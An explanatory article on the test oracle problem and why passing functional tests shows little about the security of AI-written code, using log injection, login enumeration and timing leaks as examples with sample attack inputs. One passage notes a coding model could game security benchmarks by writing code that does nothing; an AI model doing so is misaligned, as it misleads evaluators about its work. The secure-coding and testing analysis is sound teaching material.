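# The test oracle problem and the security of AI-written code: what a passing functional test suite shows

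## Test oracles, functional tests and security properties

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves correctly. A test oracle is any means of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. It may be a line of code that compares an output with a number someone worked out by hand, or a person looking at a screen. Good oracles are hard to find because for many programs nobody has written down exactly what should happen on every input, and checking by eye is slow. Researchers call this the test oracle problem.

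The test oracle problem matters for AI-written code because people judge such code mostly by tests. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, note that the leaderboards developers use to choose a coding model rank models mainly by how often their programs pass functional tests. A functional test checks whether a program does what its task description asks. A program can pass every such test and still let an attacker misuse it, so a high score does not show that the code is secure. How much the score shows about security depends on what the tests' oracles can judge.

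### Choosing inputs and judging results

Many programs keep a log, a file in which they record events as they happen so that somebody can later work out what went on. Here is a Python function that adds a user's message to one:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The last line fills in the time and the message and then ends the entry with a line break. AI models really do write this. When Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected programs from several model families by hand, they found Python code that put the message into the log unchanged, in just this pattern. The function around the pattern is only the least that will make it run. A functional test for it could look like this:

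```python
def test_log_message(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "app.log"
    log_message(path, "09:15", "hello")
    assert path.read_text() == "[09:15] Received: hello\n"
```

The test calls the function with the message "hello" and compares the file with the expected line. The function passes. A collection of such tests is a test suite. Santos de Moura and colleagues call a program that passes its functional suite "functionally plausible", which is a weaker claim than "correct" because a suite covers only some inputs.

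Whoever wrote that test had to choose an input ("hello") and decide what the correct result would be (the string after the double equals sign). Tools have become very good at choosing inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, reviews nearly four decades of research into generating test inputs automatically and finds that none of those advances help with checking the results. A tool can feed the log function ten thousand random messages in a few seconds, but without an oracle the tester can't tell whether the resulting log entries are correct.

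The testing researcher William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output that could take many forms, including tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and even informal descriptions of the design. Elaine Weyuker, another early researcher in the field, drew attention to programs that have no oracle, such as those written to find an answer that isn't already known.

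Weyuker also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, which never exceeds 1, so an output of 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong. A check like this is a partial oracle, one that judges only some inputs or some aspects of behaviour. It would catch 4.2 but miss a wrong answer of 0.5.

### Soundness and completeness

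Barr and colleagues define testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. Stimuli include explicit inputs, configuration settings, database contents and anything else that can change what the program does. Responses include explicit outputs and anything else an observer could measure, such as execution time, the state of a database or the heat the machine gives off. A test activity sequence is a series of stimuli and responses, such as "call the function with 'hello', then observe that the file holds this line".

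An oracle *D* is a partial function from test activity sequences to true or false. "Partial" has its mathematical sense here: *D* need not return a verdict on every sequence. Alongside it stands the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that returns a verdict on every sequence and is always right. Nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases, as the survey concedes, but it makes two definitions possible:

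- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*. Whatever the oracle accepts is in fact right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. Whatever is in fact right, the oracle accepts.

(In static analysis, which examines code without running it, people often use "sound" differently.)

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls it a miss when the tester believes a program has passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes it has failed although it behaved appropriately. Unsound oracles allow misses, and incomplete ones raise false alarms. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues add that oracles cannot in general be both, so testers make do with ones that are partly correct.

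Passing a suite means that *D* returned true on a finite list of sequences. The assertion in the test above covers only one message.

### A forged log entry

Suppose a user sends this instead of "hello":

```python
"hello\n[09:16] Received: refund approved"
```

The characters `\n` stand for a line break. The function copies it into the file like any other character, and the log now reads:

```text
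[09:15] Received: hello
[09:16] Received: refund approved
```

Nobody sent a message at 09:16, but the second line matches a genuine entry character for character, so someone reading the file later cannot tell that it is false.

Security specialists call this log injection or log forging. It is CWE-117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to vulnerabilities. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, and a program can contain the mistake without anyone being able to exploit it. An exploit is an input, or a series of actions, that uses the mistake to make something forbidden happen.

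MITRE's entry for the weakness, *CWE-117*, gives a Java example. A web application expects a number, receives the words "twenty-one" and logs the failure. An attacker who appends an encoded line break and more text can forge a second log entry, which records that a user named "badguy" has logged out. Attackers can use such entries to hide their activity or implicate someone else. They can also corrupt the log file's format so that software can no longer process it, or attack the program that reads it. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to secure Python describes a user name crafted to make failed login attempts look successful in the audit log.

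Why does the functional suite accept the function, then? The obvious answer is that no test contains a line break. That is true, but it is only half of the explanation. Suppose the tester adds the hostile message to the suite and works out the expected result in the natural way, from the description of what a log entry looks like:

```python
    msg = "hello\n[09:16] Received: refund approved"
    log_message(path, "09:15", msg)
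    assert path.read_text() == f"[09:15] Received: {msg}\n"
```

The vulnerable function passes again. The expected string comes from the same template as the function's output, so the two agree to the last character, forged line included. Worse, a repaired function that replaced the line break with a space would now fail. On this input the assertion accepts the wrong behaviour and rejects the right one, which makes it neither sound nor complete, and no amount of input generation would have helped. A different judgement on the same input does catch the forgery:

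```python
    assert len(path.read_text().splitlines()) == 1
```

A test that checks whether one call on an empty log leaves one line is a security oracle, meaning a check that labels a program secure or insecure with respect to a stated weakness. Specifically, it is an exploit test, since it runs the program on an attack input and looks for the forbidden effect. The oracle is very partial because it places no condition on the content of the line, so a function that wrote the same unrelated word every time would pass.

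### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four classes. The forged entry is a fair test of each class.

Specified oracles, the largest class with 317 publications, compare a program's behaviour with a formal specification or parts of one, such as assertions in the code. A specification would expose the forgery if it included the rule "each call adds exactly one entry", but not if it gave only the template for an entry. Detection therefore depends largely on whether the person who wrote the specification was thinking about attackers. The task descriptions that coding models receive may offer little help. In the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues use, the descriptions deliberately involve security-relevant operations without mentioning security.

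Derived oracles (245 publications) base the expected behaviour on another source, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Regression testing, for example, uses the old version's results as the standard for the new one. A pseudo-oracle is a second program that somebody else writes independently for the same job, and if the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Both methods are weak for the log function. If the old version has the same flaw, the regression test will pass, and two independent programs will agree if both programmers forgot the same thing. AI-written code seems especially exposed to this problem, because Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same omission in model families that different companies had trained independently. A reference version written by a second model would probably contain the same mistake.

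A third kind of derived oracle, the metamorphic relation, does better. It is a rule connecting several runs of one program. For a program *p* that computes the exponential function, *p*(0.3) × *p*(−0.3) must equal 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. For the log function, a suitable relation is that the number of new lines does not depend on the content of the message. Running the function on "hello" and on the hostile message would reveal a violation. But a tester has to come up with this relation first, which more or less means thinking of the attack.

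Implicit oracles (76 publications) require no knowledge of what a particular program is for. They rely on facts that hold for nearly all software, such as that a crash or a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data) is almost always an error. Testers commonly look for security vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing uses implicit oracles, and it works because the same oracle applies to every input. It does not detect log injection, because the function opens the file, writes to it, closes it and returns normally.

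The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge. Most of that research tries to reduce the human's work by making test cases shorter or easier to read. That doesn't solve the problem of a forged log, because the attack is meant to deceive a human reader. The secure-coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) describe an attacker splitting one entry into two to mislead an auditor. A person who sees only the log will accept it, but knowing how many messages came in makes the extra line obvious.

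### Security bugs as extra behaviour

The log function does everything in its description, but it also does something more. Thompson and Whittaker (2002), in *Testing for Software Security*, argued that this is typical of security bugs and illustrated the point with two overlapping circles. The left circle is what the software is supposed to do, and the right circle is what it actually does. The part of the left circle outside the overlap holds the ordinary bugs, where the software should have done A but did B instead, or should have done both A and B but did only A. Testers are well equipped to find these because they look for missing or wrong output. The part of the right circle outside the overlap holds behaviour that nobody specified, where the software did A as it was supposed to but also did B in the process.

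Their example is a media player that plays every audio and video format flawlessly, but writes the files to unencrypted temporary storage to do so. Anyone can pirate the films by copying them from there. A tester who checks only picture and sound will find nothing wrong, because the fault doesn't affect playback.

In Barr and colleagues' terms, the temporary file is a system response outside the explicit outputs, and the test never observes it. Thompson and Whittaker therefore advised testers to monitor side effects while verifying functions, using tools that record a program's file writes, registry changes and network traffic. This advice suits the media player but would not have been enough for the log function, where the forged line is in the same file that the functional test reads. The test can access that line but lacks a check that would identify it as forged.

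The article, written for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, gives no count of how many security bugs fit the drawing, and it qualifies its claims with "typically" and "tend to". One of its examples fits badly. Internet Explorer's Content Advisor feature by default blocked web sites without a content rating. It relied on a separate library file, and when the browser failed to load that file, users could surf without restriction. The software failed to block sites it was supposed to block, which puts the fault on the left side of the drawing. Ordinary testing presumably missed it because few testers run software with a library missing.

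The boundary between the circles also depends on the specification. If the description of the log function includes "one entry per call", the forged line plainly violates it. Such a rule is a prohibition, a requirement that a system *not* show certain behaviour, whereas the test with "hello" checks an obligation, a requirement that the system show certain behaviour. The two-circles picture is best read as a claim about what people usually leave out when they write specifications and tests, and it is convincing when read that way.

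### When extra behaviour counts as a failure

Programs do many things that nobody asked for. The log function creates the file if it does not exist, changes the file's modification time and takes up a little disk space, and nobody considers these failures. Calling the forged line a failure requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker controls and which outcomes must not happen. A reasonable one for the log function is that a stranger controls `msg`, that someone reads the log as plain text and takes each line for one event, and that no line may appear without an event behind it.

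The verdict can change if the statement changes. If `msg` comes only from fixed strings inside the program, no outsider can supply the line break, and the weakness is present but harmless. If the log may legitimately contain entries that span several lines, as error reports often do, the one-line check will raise false alarms, and the designer needs another way to mark where an entry begins.

The protection needed also depends on how people view the log. GitHub's *Log Injection*, a guidance page for the company's code-scanning tool, recommends removing line breaks from user input when people read the log as plain text. When they view it as a web page, it recommends encoding the input so that a browser will not interpret it as markup. The web page case is more dangerous because, according to SEI, a script planted in a log and opened in a browser could send the attacker the administrator's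 cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. The hostile message need not contain a line break, so the exploit test above, which counts lines, would not detect it.

The same check can be a good oracle under one threat model and an unsound one under another, because the threat model helps determine the ground truth. On DevelopSense, Bolton objected to Howden's definition mainly on similar grounds, arguing that an output is correct or incorrect only relative to some model, theory or principle. The task description supplies most of what a tester needs for functional tests, but it seldom specifies who will send the messages or how people will read the log. MITRE advises programmers to encode log output in a form that the component reading it can handle, but the three lines of `log_message` don't identify that component.

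## Formal theory: which properties tests can refute or verify

Given a threat model, "no line may appear in the log without an event behind it" is a definite requirement that `log_message` either meets or does not. The functional suite does not check it. Formal work on testing lets us ask what a pass could prove about such a requirement, and what any test could prove, however well the tester chose the input.

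### An oracle that always accepts

In 1983 the computer scientist John Gourlay described testing in terms of programs, specifications, tests and two relations between them. The relation *corr*(*p*, *s*) holds when program *p* is correct with respect to specification *s*, and *ok*(*t*, *p*, *s*) holds when the tester judges *p* correct on test *t*. Gourlay required only that a correct program pass every test: *corr*(*p*, *s*) ⇒ *ok*(*t*, *p*, *s*) for all *t*.

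Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that this condition requires very little. An oracle that accepts every program on every test meets it. If a program is not fully correct, which they suspect is the usual case, the condition does not constrain the oracle's verdict.

Staats and colleagues therefore replaced *ok* with a set of oracles from which a tester can choose. Each oracle *o*(*t*, *p*) gives a verdict on program *p* running test *t*. They also added a relation *corrₜ*(*t*, *p*, *s*), which holds exactly when *p* meets specification *s* on test *t*. Soundness (accepting only what is right) and completeness (accepting everything that is right) mean the same as in Barr and colleagues' survey, with *corrₜ* as the ground truth. Because the verdict is separate from *corrₜ*, an oracle can be wrong about a test that was run. The oracle must therefore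 be sound to justify a common defence of small suites, that the program is at least correct on the tests it passed. Staats and colleagues consider sound oracles rare in practice, because an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and stored data.

Take "no forged entries" as the specification. A typical functional check might be that the log contains the word the user sent:

```python
    assert "hello" in path.read_text()
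```

Suppose the tester runs this check on the hostile message from the log-forging example. The vulnerable function and a repaired one both pass, as does any other function that records what it receives. Among working functions, this check is therefore the oracle that always accepts. With respect to forgery, it is complete for these functions because it never rejects one that prevented forgery, and unsound because it also accepts those that allowed it. It is not complete among all functions, since a function that writes nothing forges nothing but still fails. The original suite has the further problem that it sends only "hello", so no forgery occurs during the test and even a perfect oracle would accept the vulnerable function.

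More tests don't necessarily make up for a weak oracle. In an example from Staats and colleagues, a program reads a number from −49 to 50 at each step and should output it one step later, but a mistake in the code doubles it. A tester who runs all 100 one-step tests and checks only the output can't catch the mistake, because the doubled number has not reached the output yet. Also checking the internal variable that holds the number is certain to reveal the mistake in those same tests. If the tester checks only the output, a single random two-step test has a 99% chance of catching it.

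Staats and colleagues call one oracle at least as powerful as another, on a given set of tests, if it catches every fault that the other catches. Adding a correct assertion never reduces an oracle's power. So a functional suite with the one-line check added still catches every fault it caught before, but the check can catch the forgery only if a test input provokes it.

### Obligations and prohibitions

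In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) ask which requirements a tester could settle at all by supplying inputs and observing outputs, without examining the code.

Their theory orders systems by refinement. A system *S*₁ refines *S*₂, written *S*₁ ⪯ *S*₂, when *S*₂ exhibits every behaviour of *S*₁. In the simplest version, a system is a set of input-output pairs, and one system refines another if it is a subset of it. For the log function, one pair is the message "hello" and the resulting log text. A system may contain two pairs with the same input, which represents a program whose output varies from run to run. The bottom of the order is the empty system ⊥, which never outputs anything, and the top is ⊤, or "chaos", which can produce any output for any input.

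A requirement is simply the set of systems that satisfy it. This allows an exact version of the distinction between requiring behaviour and forbidding it:

- *R* is an obligation if, whenever *S* ∈ *R* and *S* ⪯ *S′*, also *S′* ∈ *R*. Adding behaviour cannot break it.
- *R* is a prohibition if, whenever *S* ∈ *R* and *S′* ⪯ *S*, also *S′* ∈ *R*. Removing behaviour cannot break it.

"The function can answer 'hello' with the correct line" is an obligation, and "the function never adds a line without an event" is a prohibition. A requirement's type doesn't depend on its wording. A rule that forbids doing nothing is still an obligation, because every system except ⊥ satisfies it.

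The empty system, which does nothing, satisfies every prohibition that any system satisfies. Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that, in practice, a coding model can likewise avoid every weakness by writing a solution that does nothing. A benchmark that counted only security failures would give such a model full marks, so it also needs functional tests to exclude programs that are secure only because they do nothing useful.

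Only trivial requirements, which all systems satisfy or none do, are both obligations and prohibitions. Suppose a requirement is both, and some system satisfies it. A prohibition still holds when behaviour is removed, so ⊥, the system with no behaviour, must also satisfy the requirement. Adding behaviour to ⊥ can produce any system, and an obligation still holds when behaviour is added, so every system satisfies the requirement, which makes it trivial.

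Many useful requirements combine an obligation with a prohibition. For example, "Each message produces its own log line and nothing else" requires a separate log line for each message and prohibits any other effect. Thompson and Whittaker's drawing of two circles shows violated obligations as missing behaviour on the left and violated prohibitions as extra behaviour on the right.

### What a sample of behaviour can settle

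A tester sees some of what a system does, and any system that can do at least that much could have produced the same observation. Without other information, the tester knows only that the system under test is one of these systems. They always include Chaos, the system that can produce any observation.

A tester refutes a requirement by observing something that no system satisfying it could have produced. Torabi Dashti and Basin call a requirement refutable if every system that violates it can produce such an observation. They prove that every refutable requirement is a prohibition.

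Every refutable requirement is a prohibition, meaning that removing behaviour from a system that satisfies the requirement never breaks it. To prove this, let *R* be refutable, let *S* satisfy *R*, and let *S′* refine *S*, so that *S* exhibits all the behaviour of *S′*. Suppose that *S′* violates *R*. Then *S′* can produce an observation *t* that no system satisfying *R* could produce. But *S* can produce *t* too, and *S* satisfies *R*, which is a contradiction. Therefore *S′* must satisfy *R*.

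However, a test can refute any prohibition if the tester can observe enough. One run of `log_message` with the hostile message leaves two lines where there should be one, and nothing the function does later can undo that violation.

A test can never refute a nontrivial obligation. Some system satisfies the obligation. Chaos, the system that can behave in any way, has all of that system's behaviour, so it satisfies the obligation too. Since chaos could have produced whatever the tester saw, the tester can't rule out that the system under test satisfies the obligation.

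A requirement is verifiable if every system that satisfies it can yield an observation that only satisfying systems could have produced. For example, one correct log line proves that the function can write that line. No observation can verify a nontrivial prohibition. Some system violates it, so chaos, the system that can behave in any way, violates it too, and chaos could have produced the same observation.

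| | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Example | can answer "hello" with the correct line | never adds a line without an event |
| A test can refute it | no | yes |
| A test can verify it | yes | no |

A passing exploit test therefore proves less than it seems to. GitHub gives an example of a repaired program that removes line breaks before writing to the log. Applied to `log_message`, the repair looks like this:

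```python
    msg = msg.replace("\r\n", "").replace("\n", "")
```

The repaired function passes the exploit test with the hostile message, but it lets a lone carriage return (`\r`) through. Python treats a carriage return as a line break when it reads a text file, so a message with `\r` in place of `\n` still produces two lines. The one-line check would detect this, but only if someone tested that message. GitHub says only that the processing reduces log injection "to a certain extent".

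In 1970 Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason was that programs have far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin sharpen this with a result that does not depend on the number of inputs. They show that even infinitely many tests can establish only that behaviours are present, never that they are absent. The tests produce a record of what the system did, and chaos, a system that can behave in any way, could have produced the same record.

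If a bug is a forbidden behaviour, this result is a stronger form of Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. If a bug is a missing feature, the reverse holds, because tests can show that the feature is there but not that it is missing. Torabi Dashti and Basin's example is the magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers. If the requirement is that the ball can answer "ask again later", seeing that answer once verifies it, but seeing a hundred other answers in a row does not refute it.

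### The assumption of determinism

The argument that no test can refute an obligation seems too strong, because any programmer would call `log_message` broken if it left the file empty after receiving "hello". Torabi Dashti and Basin trace the discrepancy to testers' unstated assumption that programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

If someone puts a coin in a coffee machine and no coffee comes out, the machine is faulty. If someone puts a coin in a slot machine and doesn't win, nobody concludes that the machine can't pay out. Both machines have an obligation, but people expect only the coffee machine to do the same thing every time. Besides assuming that a program is consistent in this way, the tester has to assume totality, meaning that the program produces some output for every input, since a program that hangs gives the tester no output to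 compare. In practice, testers set a time limit and count a run that produces no output by then as a failure.

For a deterministic, total program, the requirement "answers 'hello' with this line" is equivalent to "never answers 'hello' with anything else." The second is a prohibition, which a test can refute. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove more generally that whenever an assumption makes a requirement refutable, there is a prohibition equivalent to that requirement for all systems that satisfy the assumption. An ordinary functional test can fail a program because the tester has implicitly turned an obligation into a prohibition.

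Black-box tests cannot verify determinism, because it is itself a prohibition on producing two different outputs for the same input. For `log_message`, reading the code is better evidence of determinism than a thousand runs, because the caller supplies the time and the rest of the function only copies data. The assumption of determinism would be much less safe if two processes wrote to the same file at once.

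Determinism also weakens the limit on verifying prohibitions. If every input has only one possible output, a tester who tries every input once has seen everything the function can do. That is feasible for a function with a handful of inputs, but not for the log function. Counting only the 96 characters made up of printable ASCII and the line break, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ messages of exactly 20 characters. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take roughly ten trillion times the age of the universe. So even when the tester assumes determinism, the number of inputs is still an obstacle, as Dijkstra originally argued.

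Because there are too many inputs to test, testers usually assume that a program treats a whole group of inputs alike, so that one test can stand for the group. The log function shows why this assumption is risky for security. Its code does treat all messages alike, because it copies every character into the file without checking it, but a line break makes a difference only to whoever reads the log.

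These limits apply to tests that sample behaviour. Static analysis and code review can show that a behaviour is absent, because they examine the code that would have to produce it. A reviewer who sees that a function replaces every line-breaking character before it writes can draw a conclusion about all messages, if the reviewer's list of such characters is complete. Torabi Dashti and Basin add that access to the code is not enough by itself. A fuzzer that reads the source only to choose better inputs still samples behaviour.

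### Properties that no single run shows

A single bad run was enough to show that the log function was faulty. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain when one run is enough to refute a property. They define a trace as the sequence of states a system passes through in one execution. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set.

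A safety property is a trace property that rules out some "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. One example is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file. Another is access control, which requires every operation to be consistent with the requester's rights. If a test records one unauthorised read, the program has violated that property.

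The requirement "every request eventually gets a response" formally forbids runs in which a request never gets a response. But a tester who has waited an hour can't rule out a response in the next minute. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that, when a tester sees only finite portions of finitely many runs, a test can refute a trace property if and only if the property is a safety property. Testing whether an attacker can make a service unavailable therefore requires a deadline, such as one second, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

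Confidentiality often can't be a trace property of any sort. Here is a simple login function:

```python
def login(accounts, name, password):
    if name not in accounts:
        return "no such user"
    if not matches(password, accounts[name]):
        return "wrong password"
    return "welcome"
```

The helper `matches` compares the password with the scrambled form in which the site stores it. Suppose the site belongs to a clinic, and the threat model includes a stranger who wants to find out whether Alice is a patient. The stranger enters "alice" and a made-up password. If Alice has an account, the answer is "wrong password", and if she does not, it is "no such user". Both answers are true, and a functional specification might well ask for both. No single run contains anything wrong. The leak lies in the difference between two runs, which a test can check directly:

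```python
def test_failed_login_hides_accounts():
    registered = login({"alice": hashed("s3cret")}, "alice", "guess")
    unregistered = login({}, "alice", "guess")
    assert registered == unregistered
```

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. As Finkbeiner (2025) summarises it in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, an observer without clearance must see exactly what they would have seen if the users with clearance had done nothing. Whether one run is acceptable therefore depends on what happens in another. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word "hyperproperty" for this kind of requirement, which applies to a system's whole set of traces rather than to each trace separately.

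The login test is closest to a variant called observational determinism. For a system with public input *l* and public output *o*, Finkbeiner's definition requires that if any two traces have the same *l*, they also have the same *o* at every moment. Changing only the secret therefore cannot change *o* in a system that meets this condition. Two runs are enough to refute it, and Clarkson and Schneider describe how to reduce such a requirement to an ordinary safety property by running two copies of the program and comparing them. Metamorphic relations also compare runs.

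Strict observational determinism would forbid logins, because the stored password is secret and a correct guess has to produce a different response from a wrong one. A realistic requirement therefore has to specify which differences are acceptable. The test above does this by comparing only failed attempts.

Some properties take more than two runs to refute. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, each harmless on its own, and must never output all *k* across its executions. If each run outputs one share, a tester needs *k* runs to see a violation.

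Tests cannot refute some confidentiality requirements, however many runs the tester compares. Another of Clarkson and Schneider's systems chooses unpredictably between outputting 0, outputting 1 and outputting a secret bit *h*. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. If some of its behaviour is removed so that it always outputs *h*, it reveals the secret on every run. Because removing behaviour can violate the policy, the policy is not a prohibition, and by Torabi Dashti and Basin's theorem it is not refutable. A tester who saw the output match the secret a thousand times would have good reason to suspect a leak, but could not prove that other outputs were impossible.

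Generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, has the same difficulty. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. To refute it, a tester would have to show that no such third run exists, and tests cannot show that a behaviour is absent.

Torabi Dashti and Basin give an even simpler case, modelled on a rule for anonymising data. Every output must be possible from at least two different inputs, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. A system that only turns input 0 into output 0 breaks the rule. If it also turns input 1 into output 0, it satisfies the rule, but if it then turns input 2 into output 1, it breaks the rule again. Since chaos, the system that can produce any output from any input, satisfies the rule, no test can refute the rule for any system.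 Torabi Dashti and Basin describe security requirements as "by and large" prohibitions, and privacy rules like this one are a reason to keep that qualification.

### Timing and the world outside the program

The obvious repair for the login function is to return "login failed" in both cases. The repaired function passes the two-run test, but it may still leak which names have accounts. Sites deliberately make password comparison slow to hinder attackers who steal the stored passwords, and this function calls `matches` only for names that exist. A stranger who times the responses can tell from a slow refusal that Alice has an account.

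A pure input-output model cannot represent this leak. Torabi Dashti and Basin note that such a model treats two systems with the same input-output pairs as the same system, even if one runs faster. Including the response time in the output makes the requirement fit the theory again. But response times vary from run to run, so the program is no longer deterministic, and a test has to compare many measurements statistically instead of checking that two times are equal. The theory leaves open what a tester can observe. Torabi Dashti and Basin mention that it is sometimes possible to learn about a sealed system by measuring the electromagnetic radiation it emits.

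The two researchers also distinguish a system's specification, which describes its behaviour at its interface, from a security requirement, which describes the world the system is in. For a laboratory with an electronic lock, the specification might be that the door opens when the lock receives a valid signal and otherwise stays shut. The security requirement is that only staff get into the laboratory. Meeting the specification satisfies this requirement only under assumptions about the environment, for example that only one person walks through each time the door opens, that staff have not lent out their cards and that the windows are closed.

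This produces two kinds of security test. To test the specification, a tester presents an invalid card and checks that the door stays shut. To test the assumptions, the tester follows a staff member through the door or tries the windows, because a lock that meets its specification offers no protection if a window is open. In this account, tests of the environment distinguish security testing from functional testing, and they are hard to make systematic or automatic. That seems right, since the most important assumptions are often unwritten.

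For the log function, counting lines tests the specification. Opening the log in the program the administrator uses would test the environment. The message with the carriage return behaves differently there, because many terminals respond to a carriage return by moving back to the start of the line and writing over the existing text. An administrator who prints the log in such a terminal would see the forged entry completely covering the genuine one, rather than on a separate line after it.

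### Security features and negative tests

Security involves obligations as well as prohibitions, and many security requirements are features that functional tests can check. A login page must admit people with the right password, an audit log must record each attempt, and a backup must restore the data. *Requirements Driven Testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), separates positive tests, which verify that security controls work as required, from negative tests, which look for flaws by misusing the application. It describes the requirements behind positive tests as typically functional, and related OWASP guidance treats the testing of security requirements as part of functional testing. A functional suite can also include negative tests, and any decent suite for a login page would check that a wrong password fails.

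This objection defeats the simple conclusion. The theorems concern the logical form of a requirement, so they apply whether the tester labels a test "functional" or "security". A functional suite that contains the one-line check and the hostile message can expose log forging as well as any security tool can.

The theorems still apply to the requirements themselves. A positive test of a security feature usually checks the less important half of it. A test in which Alice logs in with her own password shows that the page can admit her, but a page that admitted everyone would also pass. The login page is a security control because of the prohibition that comes with the feature, that nobody else may log in as Alice. A rule that locks an account after three wrong passwords is also a prohibition, though it sounds like a feature, because the program must not accept a fourth guess, even a correct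 one.

A negative test can show that the prohibition has been violated, but passing the test does not show that the prohibition always holds. If "guess" gets a stranger into Alice's account, the prohibition has failed and no further testing is needed. If "guess" does not work, the tester has learned about only one wrong password. An empty password might still work, or one that contains a fragment of a database command. This is true whether the test is called a functional test or an exploit test.

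A functional suite can therefore test only the prohibitions for which someone wrote a check, and it can show only that a program violates them. If the suite has no such check, both secure and insecure programs can pass it. Even a suite full of attack inputs cannot prove a program secure without further assumptions or inspection of the code. These results concern proof, however, and a pass might still make a flaw less likely.

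## Probability: what a pass says about an unchecked property

A pass makes a flaw less likely only if programs with the flaw pass less often than programs without it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Let *V* mean that a program is vulnerable. The odds of *V* are the probability that a program is vulnerable divided by the probability that it is not, and the rule is:

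odds of *V* after a pass = odds of *V* before the pass × P(pass | *V*) / P(pass | not *V*)

P(pass | *V*) is the share of vulnerable programs that pass the suite, and P(pass | not *V*) is the share of other programs that pass. How much a pass changes the odds that a program is vulnerable depends only on the ratio of these two shares. If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change the odds, however many tests the suite has.

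### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 C programs each read a user's name and copy it into a fixed-size block of memory. In 400 of them, the programmer forgot to check that the name fits, so an attacker can send a very long name and overwrite the neighbouring memory. A functional suite sends each program a range of ordinary names, and 90% of the vulnerable programs and 80% of the others pass. The tester then adds a crash check, which sends a 10,000-character name and rejects any program that crashes.

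| | All programs | Pass the suite | Pass the suite and the crash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 400 | 360 | 180 |
| Not vulnerable | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Share vulnerable | 40% | 43% | 27% |

Before the crash check, 840 programs pass, and 360 of them (43%) are vulnerable. Calculating with odds gives the same result: 2/3 × 0.9/0.8 = 3/4, or three vulnerable programs for every four others. The tester has thrown out 160 faulty programs, but the share of vulnerable programs is slightly higher among those that remain than in the original collection.

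The crash check halves the pass rate of the vulnerable programs, from 0.9 to 0.45. The other programs shorten or refuse the long name and keep running, so their pass rate stays at 0.8. Of the 660 programs that now pass, 180 (27%) are still vulnerable. This one extra input, with an implicit oracle, lowers the vulnerable share more than the whole functional suite does. To reduce that share to 5%, the tests would have to reject about 94% of the vulnerable programs.

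The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of passing programs that are vulnerable. Experiments can measure it by running functional and security tests on the same code. The rate depends on the programs being tested as well as on the suite. If only 5% of the programs had been vulnerable before testing, 5.6% of those that passed the same functional suite would have been vulnerable, or 2.9% with the crash check added.

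Secure programs can fail functional tests more often than vulnerable ones because a length check is extra code, and extra code can be wrong. If a programmer sets the limit at 20 characters, the program will fail a test that uses a 24-letter surname. A program that reserves memory for 20 characters but has no length check may well pass the same test, because it writes the last four letters past the end of the block and then prints the whole name correctly.

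Any defence that rejects suspicious input may also reject valid input. The log test that built its expected line from the template is an extreme case, because a pass on the hostile message was evidence that the code had the flaw.

### Four steps from a fault to a failed test

For a flaw to lower P(pass | *V*), some test has to reveal it. Testing researchers divide this into four steps, which they call reach, infect, propagate and reveal. The test must run the faulty code. The fault must then put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must spread to something the tester can observe, and an oracle must check that thing and reject it. The probability that one test reveals the fault is therefore a product:

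*q* = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(reveal | propagate)

If a suite has *n* independent tests, the fault escapes all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.01, the fault has about a 5% chance of escaping 300 tests. If any of the four factors is zero, *q* is zero and the fault always escapes.

For `log_message`, the message "hello" completes only the first step. It runs every line of the function, so a tool that measures code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) would report 100%. But it leaves the log correct, so there is no wrong state to find. The hostile message also completes the next two steps, because it puts a forged line into a file that the tester reads. Whether the test then fails depends on the check.

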